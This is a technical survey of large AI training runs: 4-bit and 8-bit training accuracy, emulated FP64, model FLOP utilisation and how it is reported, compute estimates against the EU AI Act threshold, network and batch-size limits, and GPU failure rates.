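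A fast format is useful only if models trained in it perform well. Until the 2010s, developers mostly trained in FP32. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Micikevicius and colleagues showed how to do the heavy multiplications in FP16 without losing accuracy. They kept an FP32 master copy of the parameters. Many gradients were too small for FP16 and would have become zero, so they also multiplied the model's error by a constant before the backward pass and divided the gradients by it afterwards. BF16's wider range later made this scaling largely unnecessary.

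The Chinese company DeepSeek took the next step in public with DeepSeek-V3, described in its 2024 technical report. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most of the multiplications in FP8. Small groups of numbers had their own scale factors. The company's engineers found that the chip's matrix units kept too few digits when adding up long lists of products, so they moved the partial sums to FP32 after every 128 products. They tested the recipe on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of BF16. (The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

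Nvidia then trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares it with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%, but the 4-bit model's average on coding tests was almost three points lower.

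Most of the arithmetic was in FP4, but the researchers kept about 16% of the linear layers (the layers that consist of matrix multiplications) in BF16. They also used stochastic rounding and a step that adds and subtracts the numbers in each group of 16 to spread any unusually large number across the group. Removing any of these measures made the loss worse. The run tested only accuracy. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the researchers imitated NVFP4 by rounding numbers before ordinary BF16 multiplications. That paper introduced a family of three models, and Nvidia trained the two larger ones with real FP4 instructions.

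The smaller of those two, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7% of its parameters. In a smaller test model, NVFP4 training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 training, probably because very small gradients were rounded to zero.

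*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the larger model, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The researchers had no full BF16 run for comparison, so they took the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each version in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss with the original run's. The average gap was below 0.4%. This is encouraging, but the test can't detect damage that a short period of BF16 training doesn't repair.

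Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6×10^24 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, around a sixth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. The leading companies may have privately gone much further with FP4, since developers usually don't say which formats they use.

Results also depend on the training method. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits. After 160 billion tokens, the loss was between 0.87% and 2.88% higher than in BF16. The best method kept the last four blocks of the network in BF16.

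Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several training recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gap to BF16 was under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% for one that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The recipes' ranking also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker ones looked better at first, so short tests of low-precision training are poor evidence about long runs.

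### What a 4-bit operation is worth

Kumar and colleagues tried to put the cost of low precision into a formula in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). They trained 465 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, and varied the number of bits. Fewer bits raised the loss in much the same way as fewer parameters would. If a model with N parameters uses P bits throughout, it behaves like one with

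N_eff ≈ N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant that they fitted to the results. At 16 bits the bracket is very close to 1, so almost nothing is lost. It falls faster and faster as P gets small. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits would make the best use of a given amount of computing, and that going below 4 would require disproportionately larger models.

As Agrusa and colleagues summarise it, a later study called Quartet found that rounding in the forward pass made parameters less effective and that biased rounding in the backward pass made the training data less effective.

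In Nvidia's results, the gap to BF16 shrank as the models grew, which is consistent with Kumar's formula. The gap was under 1% with 3 billion active parameters, under 0.6% with 8 billion and under 0.4% with 55 billion, though the last figure comes from a different kind of test. In the formula, a shortage of parameters accounts for less of a large model's loss, so losing a fixed share of them does less harm.

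A gap in loss can be converted very roughly into compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was inversely proportional to training compute raised to a power of about 0.05. On that basis, a loss 1% too high is equivalent to having 18% less compute, and a loss 0.4% too high to having 8% less. Later scaling laws include a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove, so under them the same gaps would correspond to a larger shortfall in compute.

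An 18% penalty is small next to the increase in peak speed, since FP4 is four to six times as fast as BF16 on Nvidia's recent chips. But training programs achieve only part of that increase. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a model with 4 billion parameters was about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. If FP4 ran four times as fast as BF16 wherever it was used, the work it sped up had taken only about 22% of the BF16 running time. The rest would have gone to work such as attention, updates and communication, which FP4 does little to speed up.

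A run that was 20% faster but ended with a 1% higher loss would have roughly no net benefit. Larger models probably gain more speed, because matrix multiplication takes up more of their time. Developers can close most of the gap in loss by finishing a run in BF16, as Dory's developers did after 4.5 trillion tokens. But an FP4 operation is clearly worth less than a BF16 operation, and a cluster's FP4 peak exaggerates how much faster it can train a model.

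### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Low-precision units can also produce 64-bit results, using a method that Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012. The idea resembles long multiplication. To work out 1234 × 5678 on a calculator that handles only two-digit numbers, you can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, multiply each part of one by each part of the other, shift the results into place and add them up. Similarly, the Ozaki scheme splits each FP64 matrix into slices of short numbers, multiplies the slices on the low-precision units and adds the results in higher precision. With 8-bit integers, it takes seven or eight slices per matrix, and so up to 64 multiplications, though some contribute too little to matter.

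A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs only about 16 matrix multiplications. It scales the numbers to integers, then works with their remainders. To multiply 6 by 8, for example, it could use 7 and 9 as divisors. Dividing 6 and 8 by 7 leaves remainders of 6 and 1, whose product is 6. Dividing them by 9 leaves 6 and 8, whose product, 48, leaves 3 when divided by 9. The only whole number below 63 that leaves 6 when divided by 7 and 3 when divided by 9 is 48, the right answer. Ozaki-II uses about 16 divisors close to 255, so that every remainder fits into 8 bits, and performs one matrix multiplication for each divisor.

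Świrydowicz and colleagues timed the method on three chips. On a B200, multiplying two 32,768-by-32,768 matrices ran at 36 teraflop/s in ordinary FP64 and at 127 with 8-bit integers. On a version of the B300, ordinary FP64 ran at 1.1 teraflop/s. Using 8-bit integers raised that only to 9, because Nvidia had cut the chip's integer units as well, but a variant of the method that uses FP8 reached 74, more than the H100's theoretical FP64 peak.

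The emulation scheme was slower than ordinary FP64 for small matrices on the B200 and the MI355X, and it could triple the memory needed for large ones. It can also be less accurate when the numbers in a matrix differ greatly in size. To test this, the researchers multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Ordinary FP64 gave the same answer as before, but the error in the emulated answer grew as the range of powers widened.

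The method also helps only with matrix multiplication. Of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, ten spend little of their time on large dense multiplications. The exception is AMD's version of LINPACK, the TOP500's test, so emulation would raise a machine's TOP500 score far more than it would speed up most scientific work. AMD has a commercial reason to stress this limit, since it sells chips with fast FP64 units, just as Nvidia has a reason to advertise 200 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 for Rubin.

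TOP500's rules partly block this kind of emulation. They ban integer emulation, including the 8-bit version, but don't mention emulation with FP8, the only version that would substantially raise a B300's score. The rules also require double-precision operations, so the editors would probably reject an FP8 result too, though the wording leaves some room for argument. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows low-precision arithmetic.

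In a conference talk, Bayraktar (2025) listed the HPL benchmark among the programs on which Nvidia was testing the integer version of emulation. The speed-up would probably be smaller than for a single large multiplication, because HPL works through its matrix in narrow strips, and Świrydowicz and colleagues saw a speed-up only when the two matrices' shared dimension was large. The extra memory emulation needs would also be a problem, because operators normally fill nearly all of a machine's memory with the matrix.

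## How much of a cluster's peak speed does a training run use?

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, each chip did about 400 teraflop/s of useful work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives this as 41% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Published figures for other large runs mostly lie between 20% and just over 50%. Some of that spread reflects how well the hardware and software worked, but some reflects only differences in what the developers counted.

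### Useful work, repeated work and lost time

Google introduced the usual measure, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. MFU compares a cluster's actual speed with the speed it would reach if every chip ran at its peak and did nothing but the model's own arithmetic:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

The PaLM formula for FLOP per token, as given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), is

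6N + 12LHQT.

The 6N term is the number of operations that use the model's parameters. The other term covers attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text. The model has L layers, each with H attention heads that work on lists of Q numbers, and the text is T tokens long. In each layer, comparing one token with T others takes about 2HQT operations, and combining the results takes another 2HQT. The backward pass needs twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is about 12HQT per layer, or 12LHQT across all layers.

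To save memory, training programs often discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts these repeated operations, but MFU does not. A program that repeated the whole forward pass would perform 8N operations per token instead of 6N, so its HFU would be a third higher than its MFU. For PaLM, which Google trained on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, the HFU was 57.8% and the MFU 46.2%, figures also given in *MLSYSIM* (2026). Repeating only selected steps nearly eliminates the difference. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for a trillion-parameter model using this method.

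Neither percentage shows how much time a cluster spends making no progress. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, gives a figure for goodput, the share of wall-clock time spent on training steps that the final model keeps. Steps lost in a crash don't count. The company pretrained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s (B300 chips paired with Nvidia's central processors), with a goodput of 77%. Other jobs on the cluster took up 1.7 days, and failures and restarts explain most of the remaining loss. MFU averaged 18% over the steps that ran. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 14% of the cluster's theoretical capacity went into steps that the final model kept.

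### One run, six percentages

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough detail to calculate an MFU. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6×10^9 chip-seconds, on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but slower links between chips. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives 343 teraflop/s per chip.

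The 343 teraflop/s is 35% of the chip's BF16 peak but only 17% of its FP8 peak, which is twice as high. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in FP8.

DeepSeek's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports 38.9% and 43.7% of the BF16 peak. Both figures are higher than 35% because they include attention. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of all possible comparisons are unnecessary. The lower figure leaves out these unnecessary comparisons, which the higher one includes.

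| Operations counted | Teraflop/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters and necessary attention | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Parameters and all attention | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Without attention, DeepSeek's figures give an operation count within 2% of 6N per token, so attention explains nearly all of the difference between the rows. Interruptions don't seem to contribute to it. DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million chip-hours is exactly its stated rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The company probably calculated the total from that rate, in which case the total excludes any time lost to failures.

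Developers don't agree on which peak to use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the BF16 peak even for FP8 runs, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines MFU with the peak for the format in use. Dividing by the BF16 peak makes it easier to compare the speed of two training methods on the same chip, but the result is no longer a true utilisation and could exceed 100% for a fast enough FP4 program. Dividing by the FP8 peak is also imperfect, because an FP8 run still does some of its work in BF16 or FP32. An MFU reported without the peak's number format can therefore correspond to two speeds that differ by a factor of two or more.

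### Published figures

Huawei has published figures for two large models it trained on its own Ascend chips, a dense model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and a mixture-of-experts model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives Nvidia's measurements of the training speed of DeepSeek-V3's design on several Nvidia chips. These are in teraflop/s, and the table converts them to percentages using the GB200's BF16 peak of 2,500 teraflop/s. The figure for GPT-3 is an estimate from the PaLM paper. All percentages for Nvidia and Google chips are relative to the 16-bit peak.

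| Model | Year | Design and total parameters | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Dense, 175 billion | V100 | 21% |
| PaLM | 2022 | Dense, 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Dense, 405 billion | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Mixture of experts, 671 billion | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% |
| Pangu Ultra | 2025 | Dense, 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | over 50% |
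| Pangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | Mixture of experts, 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, Nvidia test in BF16 | 2026 | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, Nvidia test in FP8 | 2026 | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | 42% |
| Beam | 2026 | Mixture of experts, 501 billion | 6,144 GB300 | 21% at steady speed |

MFU has not risen steadily with newer hardware. Beam's is about the same as GPT-3's was six years earlier. But a low MFU on a fast chip can still mean a high speed. Beam's chips each did about 470 teraflop/s when running steadily, compared with 400 for Llama's H100s, which had twice the MFU.

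Nvidia's test results are probably better than a real run on the same chips would achieve. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small sub-network called the router decides which experts receive each token, and it often overloads some of them. For the test, Nvidia forced the router to spread the tokens evenly. It also used 256 chips, while the large runs in the table used thousands.

The two Nvidia rows also show that training speed may rise much less than peak speed. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubled the peak but raised training speed by only 22%, from 857 to 1,048 teraflop/s. As a share of each format's peak, utilisation fell from 34% to 21%.

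### What lowers utilisation

Even a program that only multiplied large matrices would fall short of the advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, cites 794.5 teraflop/s as the most an H100 can achieve in practice, about 80% of the advertised 989. The researchers' training ran at 558 teraflop/s, or 56% of the advertised peak and 70% of the achievable one.

Large models lose more time because they don't fit on one chip. Developers often divide a model into a pipeline, with the first layers on one group of chips, the next layers on another, and so on. They also split each batch into micro-batches, so that the second group can work on one micro-batch while the first group starts the next. At the beginning of every step, the last group has to wait for work to reach it, and at the end of the step the groups run out of work one after another. Meta gives the idle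 time as a fraction of the working time:

(P − 1) / (V × M),

for a pipeline with P stages that processes M micro-batches in each step, when every stage holds V separate slices of the model. Meta used 16 stages. If each held eight slices and there were 32 micro-batches, the idle time would be 15/256, or about 6% of the working time. With 16 micro-batches, it would be 12%.

When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received half as many tokens and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. A developer can't keep enlarging the batch to avoid this, because beyond a certain size the model learns less from each additional token. In DeepSeek-V3's training, the pipeline was idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step. Huawei cut the idle share for Pangu Ultra from 30% to 7%, mainly by giving each pipeline stage several smaller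 slices of the model.

Mixture-of-experts models lose speed in other ways. The experts sit on different chips, so in each mixture-of-experts layer the program has to send every token to its chosen experts and collect the results. If one expert receives too many tokens, the other chips wait for it. Each expert's matrices are also fairly small, which makes the matrix units less efficient. Huawei's dense model reached over 50% of peak speed and its mixture-of-experts model reached 30%, which suggests how large the combined effect can be, though the two models also differ in size and software.

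Better software can recover much of the loss. Pangu Ultra MoE's training started at 18.9% of peak speed on about 4,000 chips. Huawei's engineers raised that to 30% by overlapping communication with computation, recomputing fewer intermediate results and moving experts between chips to even out the load. Reflection found that one small routine for rescaling numbers used so much of each chip that it delayed communication. Replacing it shortened every training step by 10%.

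Some reported figures fall with long texts because they leave out attention operations. Beam's MFU fell from 21% in ordinary pretraining to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Reflection doesn't count attention operations, which made up only about 2% of the work in ordinary pretraining but take a larger share as texts get longer. So the chips were probably much busier than 7.7% suggests.

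Nvidia does count attention, and its results for another model, Qwen3-235B, move in the opposite direction. When the texts grew from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, the speed on GB300s rose 18%, from 974 to 1,150 teraflop/s. If Nvidia had counted only the parameters, as Reflection does, the speed would have fallen 76%, because the GPUs processed that many fewer tokens per second.

Small models often have low MFUs too. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of about 19% to 21% for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 H100s in the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5.

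The next generation of chips may make high percentages of peak speed harder to reach. According to *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), Nvidia's Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 speed of the GB300, but its fastest links between chips are only 1.67 times as fast.

### Why LINPACK percentages are higher

Leading supercomputers usually reach 60% to 80% of their theoretical peak on LINPACK. El Capitan's 64% and LineShine's 80% are both higher than any MFU in the table, but this doesn't mean supercomputers are better run than AI clusters.

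The LINPACK and training percentages are measured against different peaks. On Eagle, Microsoft's H100 cluster, each chip contributed about 39 teraflop/s to the LINPACK result, which is 58% of its 64-bit peak. Each H100 training Llama did 400 teraflop/s, or about 40% of its 16-bit peak. The chips training Llama therefore did about ten times as many operations per second despite the lower percentage, but on much shorter numbers.

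The numerators also differ. LINPACK's numerator covers a few hours of mostly large matrix multiplication, on a problem sized to suit the machine. A training run lasts for weeks and includes a lot of work that MFU doesn't count, and its batch size depends partly on how the model learns.

Developers can, to some extent, adapt a model to the machine it trains on. Before training Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs on its Ascend chips. Among the best eight, one with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. MFU therefore depends on the model and the software as well as the cluster, so a figure for one model can't be carried over to the same company's next model.

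### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, and only some of the chips update its parameters. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the active parameters from memory but performs only about two operations with each, so its matrix units are idle most of the time for lack of data. Generating many texts at once reduces this idle time, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

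The way a program handles requests can greatly change how much of a chip's peak speed it uses. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) tested small audio models on a single H100. One model used 0.1% of the chip's peak with a simple program that handled one request at a time, and almost 10% with a program that grouped requests. Large language models may use more or less than this, but given these figures, 30% to 40% seems a poor assumption for generating text.

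Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for every chip that was training. An MFU for the training chips would therefore describe only 16% to 20% of the hardware. The training chips can also sit idle when the generating chips don't finish attempts quickly enough, and some attempts have to wait for outside programs, such as software tests.

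This matters for the total because the stage took more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining. If the chips averaged 5% of their BF16 peak, they performed about 2.9×10^24 operations, slightly fewer than in pretraining. If they averaged 35%, they performed 2×10^25, six times as many as in pretraining.

### Estimating training compute from chips and days

When outsiders know roughly how many chips a company used and for how long, but not the model's size or training data, they estimate training compute from the hardware, typically assuming a utilisation of 30% to 40%. DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are good tests of this method because their developers also published the numbers needed for the 6ND rule.

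| Pretraining run | Estimate from hardware at 30–40% | Parameters and tokens (6ND) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8–3.8×10^24 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Beam | 7.8–10.5×10^24 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |

The method works well for DeepSeek-V3 if the outsider uses the BF16 peak. Using the FP8 peak would double the estimate. For Beam, the method's estimate is 2.3 to 3.1 times too high. The right utilisation would have been about 13%, close to the 14% obtained earlier from MFU and goodput. Earlier H100 runs would have given an outsider in 2026 little reason to choose a figure that low.

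An estimate can also use the wrong number of chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,000 H100s but used at most 16,384 of them for the run. Reflection kept eight of the 72 chips in each rack out of Beam's pretraining, to use as spares and for less important jobs. Errors like these multiply, so someone who counted 50% too many chips, used an FP8 peak for a BF16 run and assumed twice the real utilisation would get six times the true figure. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a correct estimate doesn't prove that its assumptions were correct.

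A factor of two or three can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold, though it hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs a hundredfold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Beam's pretraining took a third of that. If the operations used to generate text count toward the total, an average above about 12% of the chips' BF16 peak during reinforcement learning would put Beam over the threshold.

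## How do memory, networks and failures limit large training runs?

A modern AI chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it has to perform about 300 operations for each byte it reads to reach its 16-bit peak of 989 teraflop/s. The links between chips are slower still, and an ordinary training run on thousands of chips stops when any one of them fails. These limits affect LINPACK results too, but much less.

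### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a chip can reach:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth),

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move per second. On a graph, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak and then stays flat, like a roof.

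Suppose a program multiplies two long lists of 16-bit numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Each pair takes up four bytes and needs two operations, so the intensity is 0.5 operations per byte. An H100 could run this program at no more than 1.7 teraflop/s, less than 0.2% of its peak.

Matrix multiplication does much better because it uses each number many times. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, calculates the intensity when B tokens pass through a large matrix of 16-bit parameters. Most of the data moved is the parameters, at two bytes each, and each parameter is used in two operations per token, so the intensity is about B operations per byte. An H100 therefore needs to process about 300 tokens at once to reach its peak. A training batch contains millions of tokens, so memory bandwidth is a serious limit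 only when developers divide the batch very finely.

The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. Each H100 in Meta's Llama 3 cluster had a network connection of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes (GB), per second. To run at full speed with that connection, a chip has to perform about 20,000 operations for every byte it sends. Links inside a server are faster. Nvidia lists the H100's NVLink connections at 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s in each direction, so the chip needs only about 2,200 operations per byte.

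### Why LINPACK works on slower networks

As LINPACK's matrix gets larger, the amount of calculation grows faster than the amount of data, so the processors do more calculations for each number they exchange.

Netlib's *HPL Scalability Analysis*, from the software library that distributes the benchmark program, puts this into a formula. For processors in a grid of P rows and Q columns, and leaving out delays in starting each message, the efficiency is

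1 / (1 + 3β(3P + Q) / (4γn)),

where β is the time to send one number and γ is the time for one operation. If sending data adds 20% to the calculation time, the efficiency is 83%. Doubling n on the same machine halves the addition to 10% and raises the efficiency to 91%. Operators can thus partly make up for a slow network by choosing a larger problem, up to the limit of their memory. Netlib's *HPL Frequently Asked Questions* suggests filling about 80% of it.

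The formula also shows why very large machines can do well. With four times as many processors and the same memory in each, P, Q and n all double, and the efficiency stays the same except for a slow decline caused by delays in starting messages. The run takes twice as long, but this doesn't affect the ranking, which counts only speed.

### The critical batch size

In training, batch size plays a similar role to n, because a larger batch gives the chips more work between exchanges. But each batch produces only one update of the model, and extra tokens improve that update only by making the gradient estimate less noisy.

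Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a 2018 formula by McCandlish and colleagues for how much one step reduces the loss:

reduction = maximum reduction / (1 + b_noise / b).

Here b is the batch size and b_noise measures how noisy the gradient is. When b is a tenth of b_noise, doubling the batch makes the step 83% more effective. When b equals b_noise, doubling the batch adds only 33%, for twice the computation. The critical batch size, where returns start to diminish quickly, is b_noise in this formula.

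The critical batch size rises as the model improves, so developers can use larger batches later in a run. Meta started training Llama 3.1 405B with 4 million tokens per batch, then increased this to 8 million after 252 million tokens of training and 16 million after 2.87 trillion.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) measured the limit on batch size by training models with different batch sizes and counting the steps each needed to reach the same loss. The limit depended mainly on the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which uses these results, gives the limit as proportional to the number of tokens to the power of 0.47, so ten times as many tokens allow a batch about three times as large.

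Suppose a developer increases both the parameters and the tokens tenfold, which requires 100 times the compute. The batch can grow only threefold, so the run needs 3.4 times as many steps. To finish in the same time, the cluster has to complete each step 3.4 times as fast, even though each step contains 30 times as much work. Operators running LINPACK can instead let a larger problem run for longer.

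### Four ways to divide the work

Developers have to divide a large model across chips because it doesn't fit on one. In 16-bit numbers, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The optimiser, the part of the program that calculates the updates, also keeps records for every parameter. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts these records at six times the size of the parameters. Together, the parameters and records would fill about 71 H100s before the program stored any intermediate results.

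In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients so every copy receives the same update.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. If two chips each hold half of a matrix, each can calculate only part of the result for a token, and they must add their parts together before the next calculation can start. This happens several times in every layer.

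Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips. It moves little data because only each token's list of numbers passes from one stage to the next. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

| Form | What it divides | What the chips send | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients and updated parameters | Once per step | Across the building |
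| Tensor | Each matrix | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer | Inside a server or rack |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Each token's numbers | Between stages | Between servers |
| Expert | The experts | Each token's numbers, there and back | Every mixture-of-experts layer | Inside a rack or between servers |

Large runs combine several of these forms, because that moves less data than relying heavily on one. Developers put the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta built for its later Llama 4 models. Messages to another rack in the same zone took 7 times as long to arrive as messages inside a rack. Messages to another zone took 15 times as long, and messages to another building took 30 times as long.

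### One step of Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives enough detail to estimate this traffic. In the main stage of training, 16,384 GPUs processed about 16.8 million tokens per step, each at 400 teraflop/s. By the 6ND rule, a step took

6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million / (16,384 × 400 teraflop/s) ≈ 6.2 seconds.

Meta divided each matrix among the eight GPUs of a server and the layers among 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. The cluster held 128 copies. Each GPU handled about 3.2 billion parameters. Meta exchanged gradients in 32-bit numbers, so each GPU sent about 13 GB per step, which takes 0.25 seconds at 50 GB/s. Collecting the updated parameters in 16-bit form would take another 0.13 seconds. The program can do most of this communication while the GPUs are still calculating, so it adds little time to each step.

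If every GPU had to exchange gradients for the whole model, each would send 1.6 terabytes. That would take 32 seconds, five times as long as the calculation.

Tensor parallelism moves far more data. With four exchanges per layer, two in each pass, each GPU would send roughly 240 GB per step. NVLink can carry that in about half a second, but the building's network would need almost five seconds. The GPUs would be idle for most of that time because the next calculation depends on the result. This is why Meta kept tensor parallelism inside the server.

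Meta's cluster had eight pods of 3,072 GPUs, and the links between pods could carry only a seventh of what the GPUs could send at 50 GB/s each. If every GPU had sent its gradients to another pod at once, the exchange would have taken about 1.8 seconds instead of 0.25. Meta arranged its jobs to avoid this, and for Llama 4 it raised the capacity between zones from 1/7 to 1/2.8 of what the GPUs could send.

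More GPUs would make the problem worse. With 16 times as many GPUs (about 262,000) and the same batch size, each copy of the model would receive only one text per step. The calculation would take about 0.4 seconds, no longer than the two data-parallel exchanges take, and most of the pipeline would be idle at any moment.

### How large can a training run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find out when such problems become severe. For a run of a given size, it searches the combinations of the four kinds of parallelism to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. It accounts for bandwidth and delays within and between GPUs, and represents the model as a stack of large matrix multiplications.

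For dense models on H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when training runs reached about 2×10^28 FLOP, 40 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold was 7×10^28 FLOP. The dense-model threshold was slightly higher on the older A100, at 3×10^28 FLOP, because an H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth.

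Past this point, extra GPUs help less and less. Adding GPUs cannot overcome a second limit, which they call the latency wall. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds, as does a message between GPUs, and they assume 9 microseconds for the two together. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these pairs one after another in each step, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for at most 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, the largest possible model has about 430 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2×10^31 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

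All of these limits depend heavily on the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with compute to the power of 1/6, or about 0.17. When they used an exponent of 0.33 instead, a figure from DeepSeek's researchers, the point where utilisation starts to fall moved from 2×10^28 to 3×10^33 FLOP, though they consider that exponent rather optimistic. The later measurement of 0.47 for tokens corresponds to about 0.24 for compute if parameters and tokens grow at the same rate. This is between the two assumptions and suggests that the original limit is too low, but the measurement comes from much smaller models.

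Connecting more GPUs at high speed can also raise the limit. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) covers Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs in a rack by NVLink, compared with eight in an H100 server. This lets developers spread tensor and expert parallelism over more chips without using the slower network. In the simulator, connecting any number of H100s at NVLink speed raised the limit for dense models to 4×10^29 FLOP. Racks of 72 should achieve only part of that gain, especially since their chips compute faster and so need more data per second.

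Money may run out first. A run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

### How often large clusters fail

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their simulator that GPUs never fail. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the unexpected interruptions, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

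This works out to one unexpected interruption per GPU every 51,000 hours, or almost six years. For GPU faults alone, the figure is 79,000 hours, close to the 80,000 to 100,000 that *FFTrainer* (2025) gives as typical. The individual parts are fairly reliable, but the run needs all of them at once. If failures are independent, the average time between failures in a run is the figure for one GPU divided by the number of GPUs. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that confirm this for jobs with more than 32 GPUs.

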